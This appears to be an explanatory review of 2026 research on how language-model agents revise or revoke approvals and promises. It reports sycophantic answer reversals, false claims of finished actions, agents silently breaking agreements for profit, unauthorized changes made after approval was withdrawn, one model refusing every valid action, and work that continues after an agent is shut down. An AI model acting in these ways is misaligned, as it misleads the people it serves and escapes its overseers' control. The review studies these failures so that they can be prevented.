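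Putting a misleading document above a correct one in the search results made wrong answers more common in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models instead received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This suggests that a purchasing agent checking a certificate should assemble the whole file before it decides anything.

### Giving way to the user

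Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence justifies. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier research by Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy may help explain the overreaction to criticism, but if it were the whole explanation, the model should also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

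An agent can reverse a decision after an objection without being sycophantic. If the purchasing agent cancels after the certifying body disowns the certificate, it is responding to new information. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two rates in four small open models. The first is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely suggests a wrong one and asks whether it is sure. The second is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note.

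| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user stated the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A good reviewer would have a low figure in the first column and high figures in the others. Both Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown the evidence. Ma and colleagues also found that training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at learning from evidence.

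Recent commercial models differ widely in which objections make them reverse their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven of them about 760,000 times, comparing conversations that included an objection with identical ones that did not. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently increased reversals by GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points, while a user who mildly questioned its answer increased them by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Neither objection had much effect on Opus 5. A model's response to one kind of objection barely predicted its response to the other.

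The effects were largest on questions where a model's own answers were nearly evenly split. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 25.5 percentage points more often on average after the confident opinion, but 91.7 percentage points more often on the ten questions where its answers were most evenly split. An average that includes many easy questions can therefore hide very poor judgement on hard ones.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting an error or just giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to most kinds of polite challenge by redoing the calculation, and at least 84% of the replies that did so ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and after a confident contrary opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only how often the two models changed their answers would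 make them look much more alike than they are.

Nine of the eleven models had little or no room for separate reasoning before they replied. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that when a model cannot finish reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like one general tendency to change its answer. With enough room, the model corrects itself more often than it caves in. Researchers who cut replies short may therefore have overstated how harmful objections are. However, longer reasoning does not always prevent caving in. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false claims led OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to abandon a correct judgement in 18% of trials.

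### Measuring sycophancy when nobody knows the answer

An agent usually cannot look up whether a certificate was forged, so a test that requires a known answer is of limited use. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model is consistent with itself. The model is asked for the probability of an outcome, and for how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should report after seeing the evidence.

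They also ask for that probability in three ways, giving the model the evidence alone, adding that a named third person expects the outcome, or adding that the user expects it. A rational model might adjust its estimate in response to another person's opinion, but it has no obvious reason to adjust more for the user's. On one measure, the user's opinion shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate by 0.152 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into about 54%. Slightly under half of that shift occurred because the opinion was the user's rather than a third party's. The estimate from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, shifted by 1.161, enough to turn 50% into about 76%.

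The user's opinion sometimes improved the estimate. If a model had responded too weakly to the evidence, a user who happened to favor the right side moved it closer to Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues regard this as luck, since the same influence would have made an overreacting model worse. Similarly, if a purchasing agent cancels the right order because its manager sounded annoyed, that does not show that it can judge certificates.

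### What this could mean for authorizations

I infer that these habits could carry over to authorizations. If they do, an agent could be too reluctant to revoke its own approval, and also too ready to revoke it when someone objects without giving a reason. The supplier's order shows how each tendency could lead to an error. Once the supplier has spent 20 on materials, the agent should cancel if the probability of a forgery is above 30%.

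Suppose the agent puts the probability that the certificate is forged at 10%, and an informant who is right 70% of the time says it is forged. By Bayes' rule the probability rises to about 21%, and the order should stand. If the agent overreacted as much as Gemma did on average, it would estimate about 37% and wrongly cancel the order. Now suppose the evidence supports a probability of 35%. If seeing its own approval made the agent 21 points more confident in the certificate, it would estimate 14% and wrongly let the order stand.

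The same agent could make both errors. It might dismiss an unfavourable inspection report because it had already approved the supplier, then cancel the order when a manager asked whether it was sure. If the supplier complained, the agent might give in again and reinstate the order.

Hiding the approval would remove one bias but leave the agent more exposed to the other, as Gemma was when its answer was hidden. It would also hide the supplier's reliance, which is a legitimate reason to hesitate. A firm could instead have one model estimate the probability of a forgery from the evidence, without telling it that anyone had approved the order or who was complaining. A separate step would then compare the estimate with the revocation threshold, which takes the supplier's losses into account.

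The first model's estimate would need to be checked against real outcomes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states in words mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns internally to possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right. If a firm asks its agent how sure it is and puts the reply straight into the threshold formula, the firm may be measuring how committed the agent is to the approval it already gave.

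The wording of the question could also matter. Huang and Zhang found that pressure from a user often pushed models towards answering "no", however the question was worded. An agent with that tendency would lean towards cancelling an order if asked "Is this order still safe?" and towards keeping it if asked "Should we cancel it?" Asking both questions would at least expose the inconsistency.

A written record of the grounds for an approval helps a reviewer only if the reviewer checks it. In one of Huang and Zhang's experiments, a full worked calculation helped Sonnet 4.6 keep a correct answer under pressure, but when the researchers planted an error in the calculation, it also helped the model keep the wrong answer under some challenges. The benefit for correct answers was not clear on a fresh set of problems. A confident paragraph in the file explaining why the certificate is genuine could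 likewise make a mistaken approval harder to reverse. A note giving the certificate number and the certifying body's address would let the next reviewer check the certificate.

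## How language-model agents handle cancelled and revised promises

Colleagues who share an AI assistant in a company chat rely on its promises, whereas nobody had relied on the answers tested in the experiments on stubbornness and sycophancy. If the assistant tells Alice that it will book a meeting room, she may stop looking for one. If Bob then tells it not to bother, it has to work out whether Bob can cancel its promise to Alice. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on this problem in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*

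### Standing to release a promise

Wei and colleagues use "standing" for the power to release an agent from a particular promise. The creditor, their term for the person who received the promise, always has standing. So does anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy allows to cancel. This is Singh's rule about release, except that the operator's policy replaces the group as a whole.

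Bob can release the assistant from a promise it made to him, but not from one it made to Alice. A junior colleague Alice has left in charge can cancel her room booking, but her manager can't unless the policy allows it.

The tests in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) instead let a higher-ranking user's instruction override a lower-ranking user's when the two conflict. Rank is a sensible way to choose between two jobs that compete for the assistant's time. If the same rule applied to promises, a manager could cancel Alice's room without her knowledge. Some companies might want that. Wei and colleagues accept that there is no single answer when the company has no policy, and in that case they leave a manager's own cancellation out of most of their scores.

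### The team-chat experiment

Each episode is a scripted conversation. Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. The researchers wrote this reply, so every model starts from the same promise. Other people chat and ask the assistant small questions, and someone cancels Alice's request. After either one or twenty more steps, a program announces that the agenda is final. The model can act after every step and can message Alice, who always answers truthfully.

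Wei and colleagues tested 15 situations, which differ in who speaks and what they say. They ran each one with and without a written policy, with a short and a long delay, for eight kinds of task and in three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes (15 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3). They tuned their prompts on two kinds of task and reported results for the other six, which account for 1,080 episodes.

The situations also distinguish standing from two simpler rules that often give the same answer.

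| What happens | Standing | Last speaker wins | Higher rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| A colleague Alice named cancels | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Alice's manager cancels | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead | Drop | Keep | Drop |

A model might also fail to book the room because it forgot, so some episodes contain no cancellation. Llama 3.1 8B failed to act in 64% of these. It failed to act, without asking Alice, at a similar rate (61%) when someone without standing tried to cancel, so those failures are not evidence that it was obeying that person. Some failures counted as forgetting come from a flaw in the test, where one task asks the assistant to post an announcement but never supplies the text. Some models reasonably asked for the text and got no useful answer.

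### Two opposite errors

The table gives the results without a policy, as percentages of episodes. The last two models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Failed to act when nobody cancelled | Acted after the creditor cancelled directly | Dropped the promise without asking when someone without standing cancelled | Acted when a colleague reversed the creditor's cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 69 | 18 | 94 |
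| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 39 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 39 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 0 | 64 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 8 | 58 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

Qwen3.5-9B carried out 69% of the promises that the creditor had directly cancelled, without objecting to the cancellations. In one episode, it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda became final.

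The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of episodes where a colleague of equal rank directly told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When nobody cancelled, the two models still failed to act in 31% and 17% of episodes, respectively, so the colleague's message raised the failure rate by about 58 and 66 percentage points. Both models would have looked nearly perfect on a test that included only genuine cancellations.

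GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with indirect messages. When a colleague hinted that nobody would need the room, it asked the creditor 92% of the time. But it dropped the promise in 86% of episodes when the hint came from the manager, and in 22% when it came from a colleague of equal rank.

Letting the smaller models reason before replying had much the same effect as greater size. With reasoning, Gemma carried out 9% of the promises it had been released from, down from 53% without it, counting releases by a named colleague as well as by the creditor. But it also dropped promises much more readily when told to by someone who had no authority to cancel them. Extra reasoning seems to help a model keep track of a cancellation but not judge whether it was valid. The comparison between the two Qwen models is harder to interpret because they also differed in numerical precision and software.

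### What a policy and a ledger repaired

The one-paragraph written policy allowed only the requester, or someone the requester had named, to cancel a request. Managers did not automatically have this power. If anyone else tried to cancel, the assistant was supposed to check with the requester.

With this policy, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly asked the creditor before dropping a promise. The smaller models still carried out released promises. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of doing so fell only from 67% to 62%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 21% to 49%. The experiment does not establish why Luna's rate rose.

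Wei and colleagues tested what information the models were missing by adding it from the record of each episode. A note identifying the creditor, the party to whom the assistant had made the promise, reduced invalid releases. But it also raised the rate at which Gemma carried out released promises from 53% to 74%, because the note still called the promise an "open commitment" after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered the rate to 32%. A firm's list of live approvals could cause the same problem if it gives each holder's name but not whether the approval is still in force.

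Five of the models were also tested with a ledger they kept themselves, because a working assistant has nobody to supply perfect notes. The model could record a promise and later mark it as open, released, done or on hold, with the name of whoever caused the change. The software showed it the ledger after every message. When the models had no policy, the ledger cut the share of released promises they carried out from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for GPT-6 Luna.

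But the models also recorded cancellations that should not have counted. When there was no policy and a person who lacked standing tried to cancel, GPT-6 Luna marked the promise as released 42% of the time and Llama 85%, with the other models in between. The models then followed the mistaken entry. The percentage of fully correct episodes was highest when the ledger and the policy were used together. To be fully correct, a model sometimes also had to tell the creditor what had happened.

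| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

Adding the ledger to the policy produced a gain clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no trouble remembering cancellations, went from 50% to 81% with the policy and did not need the ledger. Qwen3.5-9B still got fewer than half of the episodes right with both the policy and the ledger. For a model like that, a firm would do better to have ordinary software reject any "released" entry unless the person named in it has standing.

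The reversals in the last column of the earlier table need the same check. If only Alice can cancel her request, Bob should not be able to revive it after she cancels. Even with the policy, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma obeyed such reversals about nine times in ten.

### Second-hand reports and factual claims

Bob might instead say that Alice told him she no longer needs the room. Bob can't cancel the promise himself, but he may be right about what Alice wants, so the assistant should ask her. In the experiment, half of these reports were true. Without a policy, four of the six models asked the creditor at most 10% of the time, while Qwen3.8-27B asked 32% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%. GPT-6.1 Sol checked 89% of reports from a colleague of equal rank but none from the manager. The policy raised the models' rates of asking to between 49% and 100%.

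Bob might also say that Maple is closed on Friday. Anyone can supply a fact, so his standing doesn't matter, but the assistant should check the claim before acting on it. Each episode included a tool for checking. Without a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol used the tool in 65% of these episodes, Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, and the other four models in at most 35%.

When the claim was true, a fully correct response required the model to check the claim, drop the promise and tell the creditor why. No model did all three in more than 22% of episodes. This figure is uncertain because a language model judged whether each message gave a reason, and its judgments agreed only moderately with a human's.

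When the claim was false, GPT-6.1 Sol often used the tool but still failed to act. In many of these episodes, it went back to the person who had made the claim and waited for a reply that was not in the script. A real colleague would probably have replied, so the test may understate how well the larger models deal with facts.

### Keeping the parts of a plan that are still good

People often change part of a request instead of cancelling it. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies an agent that has already done some of the work when the request changes. For each finished step, the agent can keep the result, patch it with little work, or discard it and redo the step.

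In Chowdhury's example, an agent looking for a hotel has run a search and filtered the results by location and then by rating. Next, it will rank the remaining hotels.

| The user's new message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "Also check the reviews" | Keep all three results and add a step |
| "Never mind the fancy options" | Drop the rating filter and adjust the ranking to cover the longer list |
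| "I'd rather be near the airport" | Keep the search, but redo the location filter and everything after it |

The third message is the hard one. The rating filter was applied to a list of hotels in the wrong place, but it looks unaffected because the user has said nothing about ratings.

Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can get such cases right by looking at each step alone. Suppose the user changes the location. In one plan, the agent applied the rating filter to the output of the location filter, so the result is out of date. In another, it applied the rating filter to a list filtered only by price, so the result is still good. A rule that considers only the rating step has the same information in both plans, because the step is about ratings and the user's wishes about ratings have not changed. It must therefore give the same answer in both, so it either wrongly keeps the result in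 the first plan or wastes work by discarding it in the second.

The alternative is to ask the model only what kind of change the user has made. An ordinary program then follows the recorded dependencies and discards each step that relied on the old requirement or on the output of a discarded step. Where a small repair is enough, the program patches the step instead.

On CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks, starting again cost 119.15 units on average, while reusing everything still valid cost 67.95. GPT-4o captured 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately. When it classified the change once, it captured all of them if the user's message followed a template and 90% if it was paraphrased. Chowdhury also built a set of artificial plans with more tangled dependencies. The shares of possible savings captured on those plans were as follows.

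| Model | Each step judged alone | Each step judged with the status of the steps feeding it | Change classified once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 15% | 100% |

In the setup shown in the middle column, the models had enough information to decide every step correctly, so their failures there came from faulty reasoning. Judging step by step can work well when the dependencies are simple. On a third benchmark, GPT-4o captured 98.5% of the savings that way, though in one of the 150 cases it kept an out-of-date result and so gave a wrong answer.

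These models are old, and newer ones may reason about individual steps much better. The proof applies to any model that sees only one step, but not to one that reads the whole plan. Templates and paraphrases are also easier to classify than what real users write. Relying on a single classification is risky because one misreading affects every step that follows. On CostBench, the mistakes happened to be safe. GPT-4o sometimes mistook "that's more than I need" for a change of preference and redid work it could have kept.

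### Withdrawing part of an authorization

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to permissions. In its example, a user authorizes an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, then changes B's travel date. The system cancels the approval for B's flight, which depended on the old date, and keeps the approval for A's. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the agent asks the user to raise the limit for B, without asking them to approve the whole trip again.

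The test covered three models, each with 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Without the system, the models took at least one unsafe or unauthorized action in 75 of the 492 runs. With it, they did so in 8.

In a controlled test where the user would answer at most four requests for missing information or approval, cancelling every approval after any change prevented all unsafe actions, but the agent finished only 37.5% of the cases. The selective system also prevented all unsafe actions and finished 91.7%, because it did not use up those requests on approvals that were still good. Both Wang and colleagues' system and Chowdhury's rely on someone having recorded the dependencies correctly. Wang and colleagues' airline and retail tasks used a language model in place of a real user.

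An agent that knows what has changed must also stop acting on its old decision. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models partway through web tasks to add, correct or withdraw requirements. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to start from Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks with an added requirement. Agents in the comparison runs never received the new requirement, so those runs don't show how often agents would have succeeded if the user had stated everything at the start.

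Chowdhury found a possible remedy in 120 runs with GPT-5. When the agent kept its finished work and the whole conversation, it passed 11% of the time, no better than when it started again. It passed 52% of the time when it kept the work but saw only a short statement of what it had done and what remained. An agent that has revoked an order might likewise do better with a list of what is still in force than with the full history of its approvals.

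### Promises an agent cannot keep, and agreements it drops silently

Agents sometimes make promises they cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. Four small open models with no tools gave faulty replies to 45.9% of requests for later action. They promised something they could not do in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, but it also judged the replies. It tended to find too many failures, but the small models' rate was still at least 31.5% after correction for false alarms.

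Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. This instruction made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because their remaining failure was promising a reminder without setting one. Having a checker flag faulty replies for the model to rewrite was more effective, and caused far fewer needless refusals than giving the model strict instructions. But the rewritten reply only withdraws the promise and does not set the reminder.

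A purchasing agent that suspends an order can easily tell the supplier "we will confirm by Friday" when nothing is set to run the agent by then. The supplier then leaves its machines idle, waiting for a reply that the agent never sends. The agent should schedule its follow-up before it sends the message.

Agents also break agreements that they could have kept. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models discuss how to share a pool of resources and then buy what they needed. If their combined requests exceeded the pool, neither got anything. In 17.1% of 2,880 rounds, an agent departed without warning from what it had told its partner. This happened in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair asked for too much.

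Sometimes an agent worked out a new purchase in its private reasoning without mentioning the split it had proposed. In other cases, it noticed a more profitable option and took it. Ignorance of the partner's needs explains little of this behavior. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's full requirements, the rate of broken agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. These figures are approximate because a language model identified the broken agreements, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones for only 40 rounds.

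If an agent had announced its change of plan, its partner could have bought something else. A ledger might help by showing an agent its own agreement just before it acts, but Yao and colleagues did not test one.

### Messages about the supplier's order

Suppose the purchasing agent has authorized the custom batch of parts and then receives one of these messages.

| Message | What the agent should do |
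|---|---|
| The supplier says the firm need not take the parts | Treat the firm's promise to buy as released, and ask the firm whether it still wants them |
| An engineer at the firm says to cancel | Ask the head of purchasing |
| An engineer says the supplier wants to withdraw | Ask the supplier |
| A competitor says the certificate is forged | Ask the certifying body |
| After a cancellation, an engineer says to go ahead after all | Treat it as a request for a new authorization |

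An order contains promises in both directions, and each side can release only the other from its promise. The supplier can release the firm from its promise to pay, but not itself from its promise to deliver. Singh also allows a commitment to pass to a new creditor. If the supplier had sold its right to payment to a bank, the agent would need a release from the bank.

The rule that only the creditor can release a promise is a poor guide when the creditor is suspected of wrongdoing. Alice always told the truth in the experiment, but a supplier that forged its certificate would probably say that the certificate was genuine and that it still wanted the order. The agent needs evidence from someone else, so a competitor's tip is worth checking even though the competitor has no standing to release the promise. If the evidence is strong enough, the contract or the law gives the firm the right to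 cancel without the supplier's consent.

If the certifying body confirms the forgery, the agent should look for everything else that depended on the certificate. That might include a second batch of the same parts and a subcontractor's permission to start finishing them. An order for packaging from the same supplier might also be affected. Packaging needs no safety certificate, but the agent probably relied on the supplier's honesty when it placed the order, and nobody is likely to have recorded that. Chowdhury suggests treating a step with undeclared dependencies as if it depended on everything, which is safe but discards a lot of good work. Suspending the packaging order and inspecting a sample would waste less.

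## Revoked approvals that still take effect

An agent can decide to revoke an approval before the commit point, but the revocation may still arrive too late. It may have to pass through several systems, because one agent may approve a task, another may prepare it and an outside service may carry it out.

### One deployment, from approval to commit point

Suppose an orchestrating agent approves the release of new website code at 2:00 because the code passed its tests. A sub-agent reads the approval and begins preparing the release. At 2:20 the orchestrator learns that one of the tests was faulty and revokes the approval. At 2:30 the sub-agent asks the release service to publish the code. The service confirms that the code is the version named in the request, publishes it and reports success.

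The commit point is the moment the service switches the live site to the new code. The revocation came ten minutes earlier, but nobody told the sub-agent, and the service checked only the code, which had not changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses a similar deployment to argue that a service should check an agent's authority at the commit point, even if the agent has just checked it.

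If the sub-agent had reread the approval at 2:29, it would have seen the revocation, but it would have missed one made a few seconds later. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, rechecking stopped changes whose approval had already ended but let through every change whose approval ended just after the check. To prevent this, the service must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step.

### How the chance of being too late affects the decision

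Suppose the release would do 10 units of good if the code is sound and 90 units of harm if it is faulty. Some customers have staff on hand tonight to switch to the new version, and sending them home would waste 20. These figures are the same as in the supplier example, so the agent should revoke if the probability of a fault is above 0.30.

That assumes the revocation will arrive in time. Let s be the probability that it does, and suppose the customers send their staff home either way. Revoking is then better when

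p > (B + R/s) / (B + H)

Revoking is certain to cause the reliance loss but may not prevent the harm. If s is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If s is below about 0.22, revoking does more harm than good even when the code is certainly faulty.

The agent can avoid this problem by asking the release service to block the deployment first, and telling customers only after the service confirms the block. Customers then don't waste an evening if the revocation arrives too late, and the threshold returns to 0.30. A block also lets the agent investigate a doubtful report without the commit point passing. If a supplier is still buying materials, the agent should send both messages immediately, because the supplier loses more with every hour it isn't told.

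### Approvals that did not match the action

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 public security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The makers had fixed all 17 flaws. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script or the operator tightened its policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

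In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Some products had shown the user only part of a command, and others applied an approval to a different folder or machine.

Revoking approvals doesn't fix those twelve flaws. The fault lay in how the product matched approvals to actions, so an agent that reviewed its approvals would have found nothing wrong with them. The numbers don't measure how common either problem is, because thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro selected only advisories about actions outside an approval's scope.

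### What a service should check before it acts

Santos-Grueiro proposes that a service require a justification with up to five parts. The grant and the binding are always necessary, and the service's policy determines which of the other three apply.

| Part | What must be true | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The orchestrator has not revoked its approval |
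| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The test results still stand |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are finished | The security review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The request names the same code and the same site |
| Eligibility | This agent may still take this route | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the sub-agent |

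A single approval must be both live and up to date. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live but out of date, and approval 4 is up to date but revoked, so neither allows the change.

A careless program might check whether any approval is live and find approval 3, then check whether any approval is for version 8 and find approval 4. Both checks pass, but no current approval covers the change. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to, and to reject any combination of evidence from different justifications. A machine-checked proof shows that this works, assuming the services supplying the evidence are honest. The mixing error appeared only in cases built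 for the tests, not in any of the 17 advisories.

If the approval does not list the test results as a premise, the service will publish the code even after a test turns out to be faulty, unless the orchestrator revokes the approval. Listing too many premises causes the opposite error. In one experiment, each approval was tied to a whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field unrelated to the task blocked a harmless action.

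### What five models did when an approval changed midway

Santos-Grueiro also tested how models respond when they lose authority partway through a task. Each of the 18 tasks involved a lasting change to a record, which the model was instructed to make only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the model had begun, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed another part of the justification.

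In some runs the model received no signal. In others it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the approval's status. The service itself did not check authority in these runs. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the model completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool |
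|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's systems refused many of its requests as possible cybersecurity misuse.

The first column is weaker evidence about the models' judgement than it seems, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the model's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, the model could have discovered the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet made 9.

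A notice worked much better than a status tool for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others often didn't use the tool. An agent that revokes an approval should therefore tell the agents acting on it rather than wait for them to check. But a notice can arrive too late. In 12 of the 15 cases where Qwen completed an unauthorized change after a notice, it had sent the change at the same time as the preparation, before it could have seen the notice.

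LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its proposed change, then make the change without checking whether the facts are still the same. In a further test, the record changed during this pause. LangChain made all 28 proposed changes, although none was still authorized, and the model had no turn in which to object.

A model can also avoid unauthorized changes by refusing everything. In a simpler experiment, the models saw a record of whether the action was still valid and had to commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, saying that it needed to check again, which the experiment did not allow. This problem did not arise in the larger study, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed.

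### Success that hides a missing approval

A firm that judges agents by whether they finish their tasks may never notice these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made an unauthorized change in all three tasks. The benchmark's scorer gave them all full credit because it checks only whether the database ends in the right state.

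The same was true of software. Agents fixed bugs in a program and published the result, but their approval to publish ended after they had read it. When the release service checked only the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable published without authority in all 12 runs, and the code always passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked publication in all 12.

In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent still put its work to use after the refusal by publishing the fix to a separate test site for which it still had approval. In the other run, it stopped. These results show the value of approving a fallback in advance, but not whether agents would find one themselves, because the instructions had named the test site as a fallback. If the purchasing agent has already authorized the supplier to store finished parts, production can continue when shipping is blocked.

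### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

A firm that loses trust in a sub-agent might cancel its task, revoke its token (the digital credential that gives it access) and shut down its process. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why the work may continue even if all three steps succeed.

Cancelling a task usually means sending a request, and the system that receives the request may acknowledge it even after passing the work to another system. Revoking a token stops anyone from using that token, but the agent may already have used it to obtain another credential or to schedule a job that needs no further check. Shutting down a process ends one running program but does not affect what that program has already sent elsewhere.

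Suppose the sub-agent queued a message and reserved a delivery slot with a haulier before the firm shut it down. The firm receives confirmation of all three steps, but an hour later another program reads the message and turns the reservation into a paid booking. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that cancellations and timeouts can leave work running in the agent frameworks it tested, although the problem is rare in everyday tasks because current leading models mostly take consequential actions one at a time.

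Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority at its source and installing a block at every service that could still act on it. They tested this with a program that had already scheduled an action. The action went through in both tests where they only cancelled the task, and in the one test where they withdrew the authority without installing a block. It failed in both tests with a block, and in two more where the system had restarted or another process was working from an old copy of the records. These were small tests on local software, so they show what the block adds but not how well it would work across several companies.

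It is also hard to know when everything has stopped. Two systems can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore require an account of every message sent and allow three verdicts: stopped, not stopped and unknown. A system that never replies counts as unknown, however long the firm waits. Likewise, a purchasing agent should not tell its principal that an order has stopped just because the supplier has not objected.

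### Cutting off work that someone else authorized

The opposite mistake is to stop too much work. Suppose an inspection agent works for both the purchasing and repairs departments. If purchasing withdraws its authorization, software that shuts down everything downstream will also end the agent's inspections for the repairs department.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats authorizations as a network of links and revokes one link instead of one agent. An agent loses its authority only if every route from a trusted starting point to that agent used the withdrawn link. In the example, the inspection agent keeps working because the route through repairs is intact.

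The researchers replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each. In 320 cases where an agent had a second source of authority, their rule always kept the agent working, while shutting down everything downstream always stopped it. Another common method, which follows links only within one organisation, left at least one agent wrongly authorized in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisation's boundary. These results follow almost directly from how each method works. It is more informative that 13 of the 25 combinations had an agent with more than one source of authority, though the researchers designed the workflows themselves.

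If purchasing and repairs withdraw their approval of the inspection agent at the same time, software that checks each withdrawal separately may count the other department's approval as still in force and leave the agent running with no approval at all. In random networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one such agent about 21% of the time.

Software also has to account for how the authorizations combine. The *VERA* rule assumes that either department's approval is enough. If the firm's policy requires both, the inspection agent must stop as soon as one withdraws. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of a data export that an agent scheduled before the organisation revoked its manager's authority. The export must not proceed if it depended entirely on the manager's authority, but it may if the agent had an independent authorization. To tell these cases apart, the organisation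 needs a record of who granted the agent's permissions. A list of what each agent may do today is not enough, because the agent would have had the same permissions in both cases.

If purchasing's approval is revoked while the inspection agent is partway through a task for purchasing, the agent should not finish the task just because it also has authorization from repairs. Zhu and Wang would let the work continue only after a new decision that repairs' authority is sufficient for the same task, with no wider effects than before.

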